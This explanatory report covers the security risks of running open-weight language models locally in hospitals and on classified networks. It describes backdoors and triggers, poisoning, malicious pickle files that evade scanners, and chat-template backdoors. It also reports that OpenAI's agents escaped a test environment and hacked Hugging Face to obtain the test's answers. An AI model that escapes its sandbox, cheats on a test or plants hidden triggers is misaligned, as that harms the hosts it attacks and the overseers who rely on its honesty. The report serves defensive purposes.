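# Security risks of running third-party open-weight models locally

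## What an organization receives when it downloads a model

A large language model is a computer system that responds to text with text. Most people use one through a website or an app, while the model itself runs on computers operated by the developer or a cloud company. This is a hosted model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its learned parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Running it this way is called local, or on-premises, deployment. Hospitals and national security bodies have good reason to prefer it, since they can use the model without sending patient records or classified papers to an outside company. But they are still running files that someone else made, and they cannot tell how the model will behave by reading those files.

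### Weights, and how much "open" covers

Weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, arranged in layers. The input text is converted to numbers, which each layer of weights transforms in turn until the last layer produces the next piece of the answer. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes how the weights get their values. The developer starts from values that are often random, has the model predict the next word across an enormous body of books, articles and web pages, and keeps adjusting the weights to improve the predictions. The model learns, for example, to expect "years" after "four score and seven". This stage, called pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular job through further training on a much smaller set of examples, such as sample conversations.

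A programmer can read ordinary software because another programmer wrote it as instructions. A weights file consists of numbers, and no single line holds the rule for refusing a dangerous request or for writing a dose in milligrams. Those behaviors depend on a great many numbers at once, so a hospital's security team could open the file and learn almost nothing about how the model will respond.

"Open-weight" also means less than "open source", though people often use the terms interchangeably. Rescorla reserves "open source" for models whose entire training procedure is public, so that a third party could reproduce them. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, open-source models likewise come with their code and full training data, while the more common open-weight models keep both secret. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation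 and can lack oversight* requires only public source code, so it counts some models, such as the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi, as both. The stricter definition is more useful to a defender, because an investigator with the training data could at least search it for planted material, which isn't possible with the weights alone. Rescorla doubts that even full training data would let anyone verify in practice that a model is harmless, and that seems right given how much data there is.

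### The files in the download

A model downloaded from a model hub (a public site, such as Hugging Face, that stores model files) is usually a folder. The weights take up nearly all of the space, but the smaller files also affect what the model does.

| Part | What it does | What an altered version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold everything the model learned in training | Change the model's answers, always or only in chosen situations |
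| Settings | Tell the software how many layers the model has and how to assemble them | Make the model run badly, or direct the software to extra code |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into short pieces, gives each piece a number, and turns numbers back into text | Garble or swap words on the way in or out |
| Chat template | A small program that turns a conversation into the single run of text the model reads | Slip additional instructions into every conversation |
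| Code (sometimes) | Runs model designs that standard software does not yet support | Do anything that the user's account on the machine may do |

Some formats pack several of these parts into one file, which makes the parts easier to overlook. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats packaging and distribution as a separate security boundary because that stage determines whether users can trust the weights, the tokenizer files and the code that ships with them. Some malicious files attack the computer that opens them before the model produces any output, which is a different problem from a model that runs normally and gives bad answers.

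A model download normally doesn't include the training data or the filters and monitoring that a hosted provider runs around its model. The filters and monitoring are separate systems on the provider's machines. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that open-weight models often arrive as bare files and that the organization running them may have to supply the missing controls itself. The program that loads the weights and answers requests is a separate download. TecnoAndroid's Italian guide *AI locale, 175.000 host Ollama esposti* calls this program a runner and names Ollama and LM Studio among the common ones. An organization therefore has at least two suppliers to think about.

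### What people do to a model after its release

Few organizations run a large model exactly as its developer published it. Pre-training can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Rescorla, but fine-tuning an existing model is comparatively cheap, so a company with a few thousand medical letters can produce a medical version of someone else's model. It can publish the result as a full set of weights or as an adapter, a small file of additional weights that changes the base model's behavior.

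Quantization means storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision so that it fits on smaller hardware, with some loss of accuracy. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, a difference that can determine whether a hospital with one modest server can run it at all. People also merge two models by combining their weights. A repackager is anyone who quantizes or merges another developer's model, or uploads it again unchanged.

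Connecting a model to tools makes it an agent. As Rescorla explains, the model still only produces text, but some of that text is a request, for instance to look up a laboratory result, which a surrounding program carries out before returning the result to the model. This repeats until the task is done. An agent's mistaken request may therefore take effect before anyone sees it, unlike a chatbot's mistaken reply, which a person reads first.

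### From the training data to the hospital's server

Suppose a hospital wants a model that drafts discharge letters from doctors' notes, and follow that model from the start.

The training data comes from internet crawls, scanned books, image libraries and often the output of other models, so anyone who can publish a web page can contribute to it. Developers try to clean the data, but Rescorla thinks its size makes some contamination inevitable. Fewer people, such as contractors who write sample conversations and staff who rate answers, can contribute to the smaller fine-tuning sets, but each example in them has more influence on the model.

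The developer has more power over a model than anyone else in the chain, since its staff choose the data, run the training and decide what to release. An employee acting alone, or an intruder in the developer's network, has some of the same power. The developer may also have started from another company's weights. Some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models descend from Qwen models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, some from Meta's Llama, and some from weights that NVIDIA trained itself. *Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the family to argue that a publisher's name identifies who released a model but not everything that went into it. A hospital that rules out Chinese models by looking at the publisher could end up running a Qwen descendant released by an American company. That model might be perfectly safe, but the hospital would not have excluded Chinese models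 as it intended.

Next the developer uploads the files to a hub. Anyone who steals the developer's hub password or breaks into the hub can then replace them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, the main public hub, though CBS News did not mention any altered model files. The hub's ownership may also matter. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, NVIDIA is expected to acquire Hugging Face, which would mean that a company that publishes models also owns the main public hub.

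The original model is probably too big for the hospital's server, so its technicians look for a copy that somebody has already quantized or fine-tuned on clinical text. The person who made the copy, the repackager, can change any weight in the model, and the hospital often knows nothing about this person beyond an account name. Many altered copies are labeled as such. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which means that someone has removed a model's tendency to refuse requests. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can also weaken its built-in protections while its performance on ordinary tasks stays the same, so a well-meaning repackager may not notice the damage.

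Finally, administrators, contractors and anyone who has taken over their accounts can change the model on the hospital's own server. The hospital may also have bought transcription software with an open-weight model inside it instead of downloading a model itself. In that case, the vendor made the choices described above, and the hospital may not know what they were.

Chains of this length are typical. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that more people have usually handled an open-weight model than a closed one, with people in several countries modifying and republishing it. They note that this gives a single bad actor more opportunities to interfere and makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a harm. They add that nobody can recall a release. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to its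 hosted GPT-4o model flattered users excessively, it restored the previous version for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the old copy stays on the hospital's server until someone there replaces it.

### Poisoning, tampering, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning is planting harmful examples in the data used to train or fine-tune a model. Rescorla's example is Pravda, a Russian disinformation network that publishes large amounts of material in the hope that developers will collect it as training data. Its operators never handle a model and rely on developers to do the training.

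Tampering is changing a model's weights or accompanying files after the developer has released them. For example, a repackager might download a medical model, retrain it to favor one manufacturer's drugs, and upload it again under a nearly identical name. Tampering also includes small changes, such as adding one line to the chat template.

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a word, a date, a topic or a context. For example, a programming model might write sound code unless it detects signs that the work is for a certain government ministry, in which case it writes code with security holes. An evaluator who tests the model on general programming tasks would see nothing wrong.

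The terms overlap in practice. Poisoning and tampering are ways of changing a model, and either can produce a backdoor, though they don't always. The drug-favoring model described above, for example, has no trigger and is biased toward the manufacturer in every conversation. A developer can also deliberately train in a backdoor without any outside attacker.

### Three ways for a source to be untrustworthy

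The developer may intend harm. In that case, proof that the files are genuine only confirms that the organization has the harmful version. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs raise this concern about Chinese open-weight models, noting in Help Net Security that a developer may have added particular fine-tuning "for reasons that may be opaque". A developer in any country could do this, but it most concerns American and European security agencies because the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories, as Rescorla points out. The organization then has to decide whether to trust the developer, and a technical check of the files cannot settle that.

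An honest developer may have trained on poisoned data without knowing it. Its good reputation does not protect the buyer in this case, and the files would pass a check of their cryptographic signature, which confirms who published a file and that nobody has altered it. But the developer is on the buyer's side, so it can search its own training data, help to investigate a suspicious answer and publish a repaired model.

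The developer's release may also have been sound but altered afterwards by someone else, whether at the hub, during repackaging or on the hospital's own network. This case is the easiest to handle because there is a good original to compare against. If the developer published a signature, a changed file will fail the check. But a legitimate quantized copy also differs from the original in nearly every weight, so a mismatch alone cannot distinguish a helpful repackager from a hostile one.

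All of these would look like the same ordinary mistake to a doctor reading a bad discharge letter. Rescorla thinks deliberate misbehavior is hard to pick out because models make many mistakes without anyone intending harm.

### Which fears local deployment answers

The most common fear that leads organizations to run models locally is that the developer will read, keep, leak or hand over what their staff type. Running the model in-house addresses this fear, but if an outside company runs the model, that company still receives the data. In Rescorla's transcription example, the patient's words don't reach the model's developer, but they do reach the transcription company. Chang and colleagues likewise note that an organization can run a foreign open-weight model without the publisher keeping any access to it or control over it.

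Local deployment also gives the hospital a model that stays the same, an advantage over hosted models that is easy to undervalue. The provider of a hosted model can change it at any time and can treat one customer differently from the rest. The hospital can test a downloaded copy for as long as it likes before using it.

Testing a downloaded model does not establish that it will behave as expected, because tests cover only the situations the testers thought of. Rescorla warns that a developer could build a model that performs normally under test and maliciously in use. A backdoor in the weights would be present whether the model runs on a hospital's own server or in a cloud company's data center, but a hospital that runs the model itself is also responsible for detecting the backdoor.

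## How local deployment keeps patient and national security data in-house

A doctor who asks a language model to turn consultation notes into a discharge letter gives it the patient's name, date of birth, diagnosis and medication, and perhaps a remark about drinking or a violent partner. Where the model runs largely determines who can read this information besides the people treating the patient.

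### Where a clinical note travels

When a hospital uses a hosted model, an application that it wrote or bought from a vendor takes the patient's note from the record system. If the application runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives the note before the model provider does. The application encrypts the note before sending it over the internet, so network companies cannot read it in transit. But the model works on unencrypted text, so the provider's machines must decrypt the note.

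The provider may be the model's developer or a cloud company that runs the model under license. Its filters scan the note for prohibited requests, its servers produce the letter, and its logging systems may store both. Providers commonly keep requests for a time to look for abuse, and some employees can read the ones the filters flag. Subcontractors that supply computers or monitoring may also have access. A court or government agency with jurisdiction over any of these companies can demand the data they have stored.

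When a hospital uses a local model to draft a letter from a patient's note, the note travels over the hospital's own network to a server in its own data center, and the letter comes back the same way. The developer and the model hub are not involved after the download. Running the model does not change its weights, so the note does not become part of the model. Notes can become part of the model only if the hospital fine-tunes it on them, which produces a new file worth stealing.

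| Party | With a hosted model | With a local model |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff with access to the record | Can read the note | Can read the note |
| Hospital IT administrators | Can read copies in the application | Can read copies in the application, on the model server and in backups |
| Application vendor | Receives the note if the application runs on its servers | Sees the note only if it has remote access to the hospital's systems |
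| Company running the model | Processes the note and may store it | There is no such company |
| That company's subcontractors | May process or store the note | Receive nothing |
| Model developer | Receives the note if it runs the service, or if its agreement with the cloud company allows it | Receives nothing |
| Courts and government agencies | Can demand copies from the hospital and from each company that stored one | Can demand copies from the hospital |

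The right-hand column applies only if the server makes no outbound connections. A hospital has to arrange and check this, because the software that runs the model may look for updates, send usage statistics to its maker or fetch missing files from a hub. The column also applies only if nobody has left the server reachable from the internet by mistake.

### What HIPAA and the GDPR require

The main health privacy laws in the United States and Europe allow hospitals to use outside companies and mostly regulate the terms.

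In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds hospitals, most doctors and health insurers. Outside companies that handle patient data for them are called business associates under the law. In October 2016 the Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces HIPAA, published guidance on cloud computing. Mintz's *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016) explains that a cloud company is a business associate if it creates, receives, maintains or transmits electronic patient data for a hospital.

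Cloud companies wanted a narrower reading, and some compared themselves to internet service providers, which merely pass data along. The department rejected the comparison because a cloud company that stores patient data has continuing access to it, according to the National Law Review. The rule also applies to a company that stores only encrypted records and has no key. It applies even more clearly to a company running a hosted model, because its machines have to decrypt the note.

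The hospital and the business associate must sign an agreement. According to the law firm Hunton, its main contents are the permitted uses of the data, the safeguards the company must apply, and a duty to report back to the hospital. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR addresses business associate concerns for cloud services* notes that a subcontractor handling patient data for the cloud company is also a business associate and needs its own agreement. The department has enforced this requirement. JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* describes a settlement with an organization that had stored data on more than 3,000 people with a cloud company without ever signing an agreement.

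An American hospital can lawfully send patient notes to a hosted model if it has the right contract with the provider. A doctor who pastes the same notes into a free consumer chatbot usually has no such contract, which makes this a violation even if it causes no harm.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar structure with stricter conditions. The hospital is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the model provider is its processor. Health data is a special category that organizations may use only on certain grounds, such as providing care. The contract must require the processor to follow the hospital's documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure it adequately. The processor must also get the hospital's authorization to use subcontractors, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. Sending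 data outside the European Economic Area requires a further legal basis, such as an official finding that the destination protects data adequately or standard contract clauses. This requirement is awkward for European hospitals because many of the leading hosted models come from American companies.

HIPAA and the GDPR both allow some disclosure of patient information to companies that host models. The 2016 guidance shows this for HIPAA, and the GDPR's rules on processors would have no purpose if it banned such disclosure. *Bridging the gap* (Workum, van de Sande and colleagues, 2025), a guide to adopting language models in healthcare, overstates the prohibition in stating that both laws forbid disclosing patient information to third parties, including those companies. The same guide recommends contract terms for outside hosts.

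Running the model locally removes the outside processor, along with the agreements and transfer rules that come with one. The hospital still has to control who can see patient data, protect the server and investigate breaches. Medical device rules also don't depend on where the model runs. Workum and colleagues point out that software used to guide diagnosis or treatment may count as a medical device, which in the European Union needs a formal assessment before use.

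### Contracts, rented servers and removing names

If the law permits hosted models, a hospital has to ask what local deployment adds to a good contract. Workum and colleagues want any such contract to forbid the provider from keeping the data or training on it, and they want an encrypted connection between the hospital and the host. Those terms address the most common worry, but the hospital can't check that the provider complies, and a contract doesn't stop an intruder from reading notes on the provider's machines while the model is processing them. However, a large provider probably has more security staff than a regional hospital. For a hospital with a weak IT department, a well-drafted contract may protect patients better than a neglected local server.

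A hospital can also run an open-weight model on a server rented from a cloud company. The model's developer then receives no patient data, and the hospital chooses the model and decides when to change it. The cloud company is still a business associate or processor, so the hospital needs a contract with it, but one fewer company handles the data.

The third approach is to remove identifying details before sending the note out. HIPAA stops applying to data once the hospital has removed 18 listed kinds of identifier or a qualified expert has determined that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The GDPR is stricter, and a hospital that replaces names with codes but keeps the key still holds personal data under it.

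Removing the details reliably is also difficult. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tested six open-weight models on this task at the university hospital in Lausanne, using 3,687 French clinical documents in which annotators had marked names, dates, addresses and other identifiers. They measured F1, which combines the share of identifiers a model found with the share of its findings that were correct. A perfect score is 1, and the best general-purpose models reached 0.34. Five of the six scored zero on names, and one of them answered "John Doe" every time. The researchers suspect that its safety training taught it to avoid real names.

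An older, much smaller kind of model, which the hospital had trained on 3,010 of its own annotated documents, scored 0.94 and can also run on the hospital's machines. But it scored only 0.79 on addresses and 0.74 on ages, so notes it cleaned for an outside company would still contain some of these details. Even a note without a name can identify someone with a rare disease in a small town.

### What hospitals got, and what they paid

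The university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, opened a local language model platform to its staff in March 2025. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and a survey of its users two months later. The platform ran Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, an open-weight model from Meta that reads both images and text and has about 90 billion weights, on a server with one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. At 16 bits per weight, the model would take up about 180 gigabytes, but the processor has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the hospital was presumably running a copy quantized to fewer bits per weight.

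Of the 1,484 employees whom the hospital considered potential users, 322 had registered. The team surveyed all 322 and received 91 complete answers. About 60% of respondents rated the quality of the answers extremely or moderately satisfactory, and 44% said that the platform saved them at least half an hour a week. Twelve complained of false answers, such as invented references. The researchers warn that enthusiasts were probably more likely to respond and that nobody measured the time saved. The survey also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how a hosted model would have done.

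The researchers estimate that running the model locally costs about €150 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), compared with €10 to €15 for the output of a commercial hosted model. They assume the server runs for two years, 12 hours each working day, and produces 25.3 tokens a second. If it produced text continuously during those hours, it would generate roughly 550 million tokens, which implies a total cost of around €80,000. Spread over 322 users, that is about €10 a month each, close to the price of an ordinary software subscription.

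The total bill is therefore smaller than you would expect from the tenfold difference in cost per token. However, the estimate leaves out hardware maintenance, upgrades and security patches, which all require labor. Grünig and colleagues say that local systems demand a lot of engineering, energy and hardware, but they accept the expense in exchange for independence from outside providers. They also think a rented server in a European data center might be a better compromise for many hospitals.

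The Lausanne hospital had less to work with. Its three older graphics processors offered 72 gigabytes of memory between them, and the researchers chose models of 8 to 24 billion weights to suit. They gave the models instructions without examples and without any further training. One test hid two invented sentences about a purple dinosaur named Jackson in long discharge letters and then asked for the dinosaur's color. The best model's F1 score was above 0.99. On real clinical tasks the results were much worse:

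- In 400 letters from the cancer department, the best model scored 0.35 at identifying the side effects of immune therapy.
- Asked to suggest diagnoses and treatments for ten neurology cases, no model earned a "satisfied" rating from the three doctors on any criterion.
- No model wrote patient-friendly versions of discharge letters that two doctors found satisfactory overall.

Translation from French to English went better. Doctors found no invented content in 20 letters translated by a general model from the French company Mistral. A model fine-tuned for medicine, which a hospital choosing by label would have picked, invented content in 11 of the 20, compared with two for the general model it was based on. The researchers attribute part of the failure to the fine-tuning, which had left the model cutting off long outputs.

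These samples are small, and all six models date from around 2024 or early 2025. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are a poor guide to what the same hospital could run today. The method is still useful, though. Xu and colleagues recommend that each hospital build a test from its own documents before deploying a model, and the gap between the dinosaur test and the neurology cases supports this.

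A more recent study from Taiwan, *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used 6,000 radiology reports from three branches of a hospital. The task was to recognize when a report rules something out, as in "no evidence of fracture", so that an alert system would not react to the word "fracture". On 1,200 test reports, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat scored an F1 of 0.974 after seeing ten examples. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 scored 0.957, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.950.

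The proprietary model beat Gemma by less than two points, and the researchers had refined their instructions using GPT-5.3 Chat, which may have favored it. The study also didn't test local deployment, because the team sent the reports to all three models over the internet after removing record numbers, dates and similar details. This makes it an example of the third approach above.

Small models that the Taiwanese team trained on reports labeled by doctors scored 0.982 to 0.985, beating all three large models. Running a small model over the whole test set cost about one cent, compared with $21.80 for GPT-5.3 Chat. Lausanne's best model for finding identifiers was of the same type. For a narrow, repetitive task, a hospital may do best with a small specialized model that a modest server can run. Its main expense would be staff time for labeling, which the Taiwanese team estimated at 63 to 126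 hours for the 4,200 training reports.

Using Gemma 4 to label training data may save most of the hours doctors would spend on it. One small model's score fell only from 0.977 when trained on doctors' labels to 0.970 when trained on Gemma's. Since Gemma's weights are public, a hospital with suitable hardware could also do the labeling in-house.

Proprietary models have a clearer advantage in broader work. Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues (2026) reviewed models that extract information from medical text in *A review for navigating the trade-offs*. They concluded that proprietary models are better at complex reasoning and at following strict output formats, while open models allow local control and closer auditing. A hospital that keeps everything in-house may therefore give up some accuracy, which would hurt patients as well.

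### Classified networks

A hospital can choose between a contract with a hosted provider and running a model on its own server. An intelligence agency handling secret documents usually can't, because governments require classified information to be processed on systems approved for its level of secrecy and accessed only by people with the right clearance. An ordinary hosted service doesn't meet these requirements. It is connected to the internet, its engineers lack clearances, and it may process requests from many customers on the same machines, possibly in another country. An analyst who pasted a secret cable into one would have disclosed it, whatever the provider promised about retention, and security staff would have to trace and erase every copy.

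Agencies therefore keep their most sensitive work on networks behind an air gap, with no connection to any outside network. An open-weight model suits such a network well because, once its files are inside, it needs nothing from outside to run. A typical transfer goes like this:

1. Staff download the model on a separate machine with internet access, along with the serving software and every code library that the software depends on, since the isolated network can't fetch a missing piece later.
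2. They compare the files with the publisher's checksums or signatures, scan them for malicious code and test the model on unclassified material.
3. They copy the approved files to removable media, or send them through a device built to let data pass in one direction only.
4. Staff on the inside check the files again, install them and run further tests before analysts get access.

Moving a model onto a classified network usually takes time because of the review rather than the file size, since even a very large model fits on a portable drive. After that, moving material out of the network is much harder than moving it in. Error reports that would help a developer fix a fault may contain secrets and have to stay on the network. If the agency fine-tunes a model on classified documents, it has to protect the model like the documents, since the weights may retain some of their contents.

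Government agencies can use proprietary models under similar protection in accredited government clouds. Cloud companies have built separate data centers for government work, staffed by people with clearances and, at the higher levels, cut off from the public internet. The U.S. Department of Defense grades cloud services by impact level, and level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-4 available to American intelligence agencies in such a cloud in 2024, and in June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of its Claude models for national security agencies working in classified settings. The agency gets a strong model without buying or running the hardware, but it depends on the company's staff, prices and willingness to keep supplying the service, and it can't take a copy of the model to examine.

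Updates reach classified systems late whether the model runs on an isolated network or in a government cloud. On an isolated network, each new version of the model or its software must be downloaded, scanned, transferred and tested, just as the first was. Approval usually applies to a particular configuration, so a substantial change may need a new review. A government cloud has its own approvals, and the company has to install new models there separately from its public service.

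A delay of several months in updating the model mostly means that analysts use an older one. A delay in updating the serving software is more serious, because a security hole that its maker has already fixed may stay open on the isolated network. The air gap makes the hole harder to reach from outside but does not protect against an insider or a malicious file brought in with a transfer. The agency would also be slower to respond if researchers discovered a backdoor in a popular open-weight model, because it would have to notice the announcement on one network and act on it on another.

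### Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in

One of the best-documented recent cases for running a model locally comes from outside medicine and government. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and obtained some internal datasets and several credentials. According to Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026), the agents were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking.

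Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events left by the agents. It wanted the models to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether an investigator or an attacker submits it. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The company reports that the analysis took hours, when it would normally take days.

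Hugging Face says a separate monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the attack. The company doesn't name that model and mentions GLM-5.2 only in connection with the later analysis, so its account doesn't support Fortune's (2026) report that GLM-5.2 also helped to detect the attack.

Hugging Face notes a second benefit of its work with GLM-5.2, which is that no attacker data, and none of the credentials in the log, left its environment. Its earlier requests had already gone to commercial providers, which had to receive them in order to block them. Hugging Face says those requests contained large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, but does not say whether anyone had removed the credentials first. A team in an emergency may well not stop to do so, so Hugging Face's advice to choose, vet and install a capable model before an incident seems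 sensible.

Following that advice is expensive. Forkast gives GLM-5.2's size as 744 billion weights. At 4 bits each, they would take up about 370 gigabytes, which would require at least five processors like Magdeburg's single one. The text being analyzed would need additional memory. Hugging Face had the machines and the expertise to use them at short notice. A district hospital hit by ransomware would have neither, and would probably have to settle for a smaller model or hire an outside firm.

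Vetting a model is harder than obtaining it. An organization that uses a local model to investigate a breach gives it a full account of the organization's weaknesses and relies on its answer to decide which passwords to change. Hugging Face reported no problem with GLM-5.2, but a model that left one stolen credential off its list would have done real damage without sending any data outside. Some government bodies could not have used GLM-5.2 because their rules exclude Chinese models.

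### What data control does not cover

Local deployment keeps outsiders away from the data but does little to stop insiders from misusing it. A clerk who wants to know why a neighbor was in the hospital can already search the records, and a model connected to those records may make the search easier. The risk grows if the model has its own account with access to every record, because anyone who can ask it a question may then learn what they contain. The hospital needs the system to retrieve only the records that the person asking is allowed to see.

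If the local model is slow or keeps inventing references, some doctors will paste their notes into a consumer chatbot on their phones, and patient data will leave the hospital despite the local server.

Logs create a similar problem. A hospital needs a record of who asked what to investigate misuse and trace how an error got into a letter. But a log that stores full conversations is a second archive of patient data, often with weaker controls than the medical record. Engineers may copy it to a test machine to diagnose a fault, and backups may preserve conversations that the hospital meant to delete. The provider of a hosted model is responsible for at least some of this, but a hospital that runs its own model has to decide how long to keep the logs, who may read them and whether they need to contain the notes at all.

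Running a model locally does not make its output more accurate. The fine-tuned medical model in Lausanne ran entirely on the hospital's own server, yet it added invented content to more than half of its translations. If a doctor signs a letter containing an invented allergy, the error enters the patient's record and may affect treatment years later. Magdeburg's team hopes to offer agents next, and then the model's mistakes, or any behavior planted in it, could affect the hospital's systems directly.

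## Attacks through model files and serving software

Running a model in-house means opening files from outside on a machine that can reach patient records or classified papers. An attacker can get into that machine without tampering with the weights, through the smaller files in the download, the file format or the serving program. Attackers have already used several of these routes. These attacks are easier to defend against than a backdoor in the weights, because defenders can read a template or a program, choose a safer file format and install updates.

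### Why opening a model file can run code

Most people who build models write in Python, and for years they saved their models with pickle, Python's built-in tool for storing almost any object in a file. A pickle file holds a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out when a program loads the file. Most of the instructions do something simple, such as making a list, but one kind fetches a function by name from the software on the computer, and another runs that function with inputs from the file.

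Model files in Python's pickle format can contain instructions to import functions and call them. Ordinary models need these instructions to turn stored numbers back into arrays of weights, but an attacker can use them to start any program that the user could start, such as one that copies passwords to an outside server. The program starts while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model, and the model may work normally afterwards.

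Kellas, Li and colleagues note in *PickleBall* (2025) that security researchers have warned about pickle since 2011. The team checked the file types in all 16,661 Hugging Face repositories (the folders in which publishers keep a model's files) that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. About 45% contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model only in that format, including 29 of the hundred most downloaded.

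The count covers models of every kind. A hospital that downloads a well-known language model today will usually find a safer format available. It is more likely to encounter pickle files with the small specialized models that do well at narrow tasks like finding names in clinical notes. One of the researchers' examples is a model of this type from the Flair library, with more than a million downloads. It's harmless, but users have to open a pickle file to run it.

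### What scans of Hugging Face have found

Estimates of the number of malicious models vary widely. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one academic scan that found 91 among roughly 760,000 models, or about one in 8,000, and another that found 14 among 12,793, or about one in 900. The security company JFrog counted 495 malicious models on Hugging Face in its 2026 report, according to CIO Influence.

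Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, gives a much larger number in *4M Models Scanned*. By April 2025 it had reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the code is for, so this total includes legitimate models in a risky format, and the number of actual attacks is probably far smaller. The Next Web (2026) nevertheless uses the figure to argue that the problem has grown since security firms found the first malicious models around 2024.

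The academic scans suggest that a model picked at random is very unlikely to be malicious, but users don't pick models at random. Attackers imitate popular names and offer variants that the original developer won't release, so a technician searching for an unusual version of a famous model runs a higher risk than one who goes to the developer's own page.

### Why scanners miss malicious files

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with Picklescan, which it built with Microsoft, and with scanners from JFrog and Protect AI. A typical pickle scanner identifies the functions a file would call, without running the file, and checks them against a list of dangerous ones. This works well against familiar attacks, but it fails when an attacker uses a dangerous function that isn't on the list or reaches a listed function indirectly through a harmless one. Python has so many add-on libraries that nobody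 can complete the list.

Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Pradhan and colleagues later tested ten scanners and four hubs with new ways of disguising malicious files, and the most effective one evaded the scanners 63% of the time.

False alarms are also a problem. Hugging Face's scanner marks the harmless Flair model as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues could confirm it was safe only by reading the library's source code. Few hospital technicians would do that, so most would either give up a useful model or learn to click past the warning.

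PyTorch, the main software library for building models, is stricter. Its restricted loader runs only functions on a short approved list and has been the default since version 2.6. However, when Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15% contained a model that this loader could not open. Some library developers respond by turning the loader off, often without their users noticing. Pradhan and colleagues also found a way to bypass it.

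The PickleBall tool analyzes a library's source code to determine which functions its models should need, and blocks the rest. In tests it stopped all 84 malicious models but also failed to load about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones. Each of these defenses tries to separate harmless instructions from malicious ones, and using a file that contains no instructions is simpler.

### Formats that store only data

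In 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, a file format for storing model weights. A safetensors file begins with a list of the name, size and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves as numbers. The loading program copies these numbers into memory. Nothing in the file can call a function, so loading it can't run code the way loading a pickle file can. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure following independent audits.

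An organization that needs a model available only as a pickle file can convert it to safetensors. Staff open the file once on a disposable machine with no network connection or sensitive data, save the weights in the new format, and wipe the machine. Even if the pickle file runs malicious code on the disposable machine, the converted file can't run code on the organization's server.

Kellas and colleagues found that publishers often leave the old pickle version of a model next to the new one for compatibility, so staff who copy the whole repository get both. A rule that blocks pickle downloads prevents this.

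People who run models on modest hardware mostly use another format, GGUF, which packs the weights, tokenizer, settings and chat template into one file. Most quantized models come in this format. Like safetensors, GGUF contains no instructions that run on loading. However, the programs that read it use only the data at the positions given at the start of the file and ignore everything else, so an attacker can add a complete malicious program after the last weight without affecting the model. The added program does nothing unless something else extracts and starts it. A safetensors loader would reject a file with extra material at the end.

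The safety of a data-only format also depends on the program that reads it. In early 2024, Cisco's security researchers reported several memory errors in llama.cpp's reader for GGUF, a format designed for that program. An attacker could have exploited them to run code through a crafted model file. The project fixed the errors. Developers can fix bugs like these one by one, unlike the risk from pickle, which runs code by design.

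### Backdoors in the chat template

During fine-tuning, a chat model learns from conversations in a particular layout, with markers that show who is speaking and where the answer should begin. Each time someone sends a message, the serving program runs the chat template on the whole conversation to reproduce that layout. The template puts the organization's standing instructions first, then the messages with their markers, and finally the marker that opens the model's answer.

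Templates are programs that need conditions and loops. For example, a template may have to describe the available tools to the model, but only if there are any. The same kind of condition can check whether a user's message contains a certain phrase and, if so, add an instruction that the user never sees. The instruction appears in the same position as the organization's own instructions, and the model tends to follow it.

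Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested how well this attack works on 18 models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, from seven families including Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They changed fewer than ten lines of each model's template and left its weights unchanged. They compared the original and altered templates, each with and without the trigger, an ordinary phrase a user might well type.

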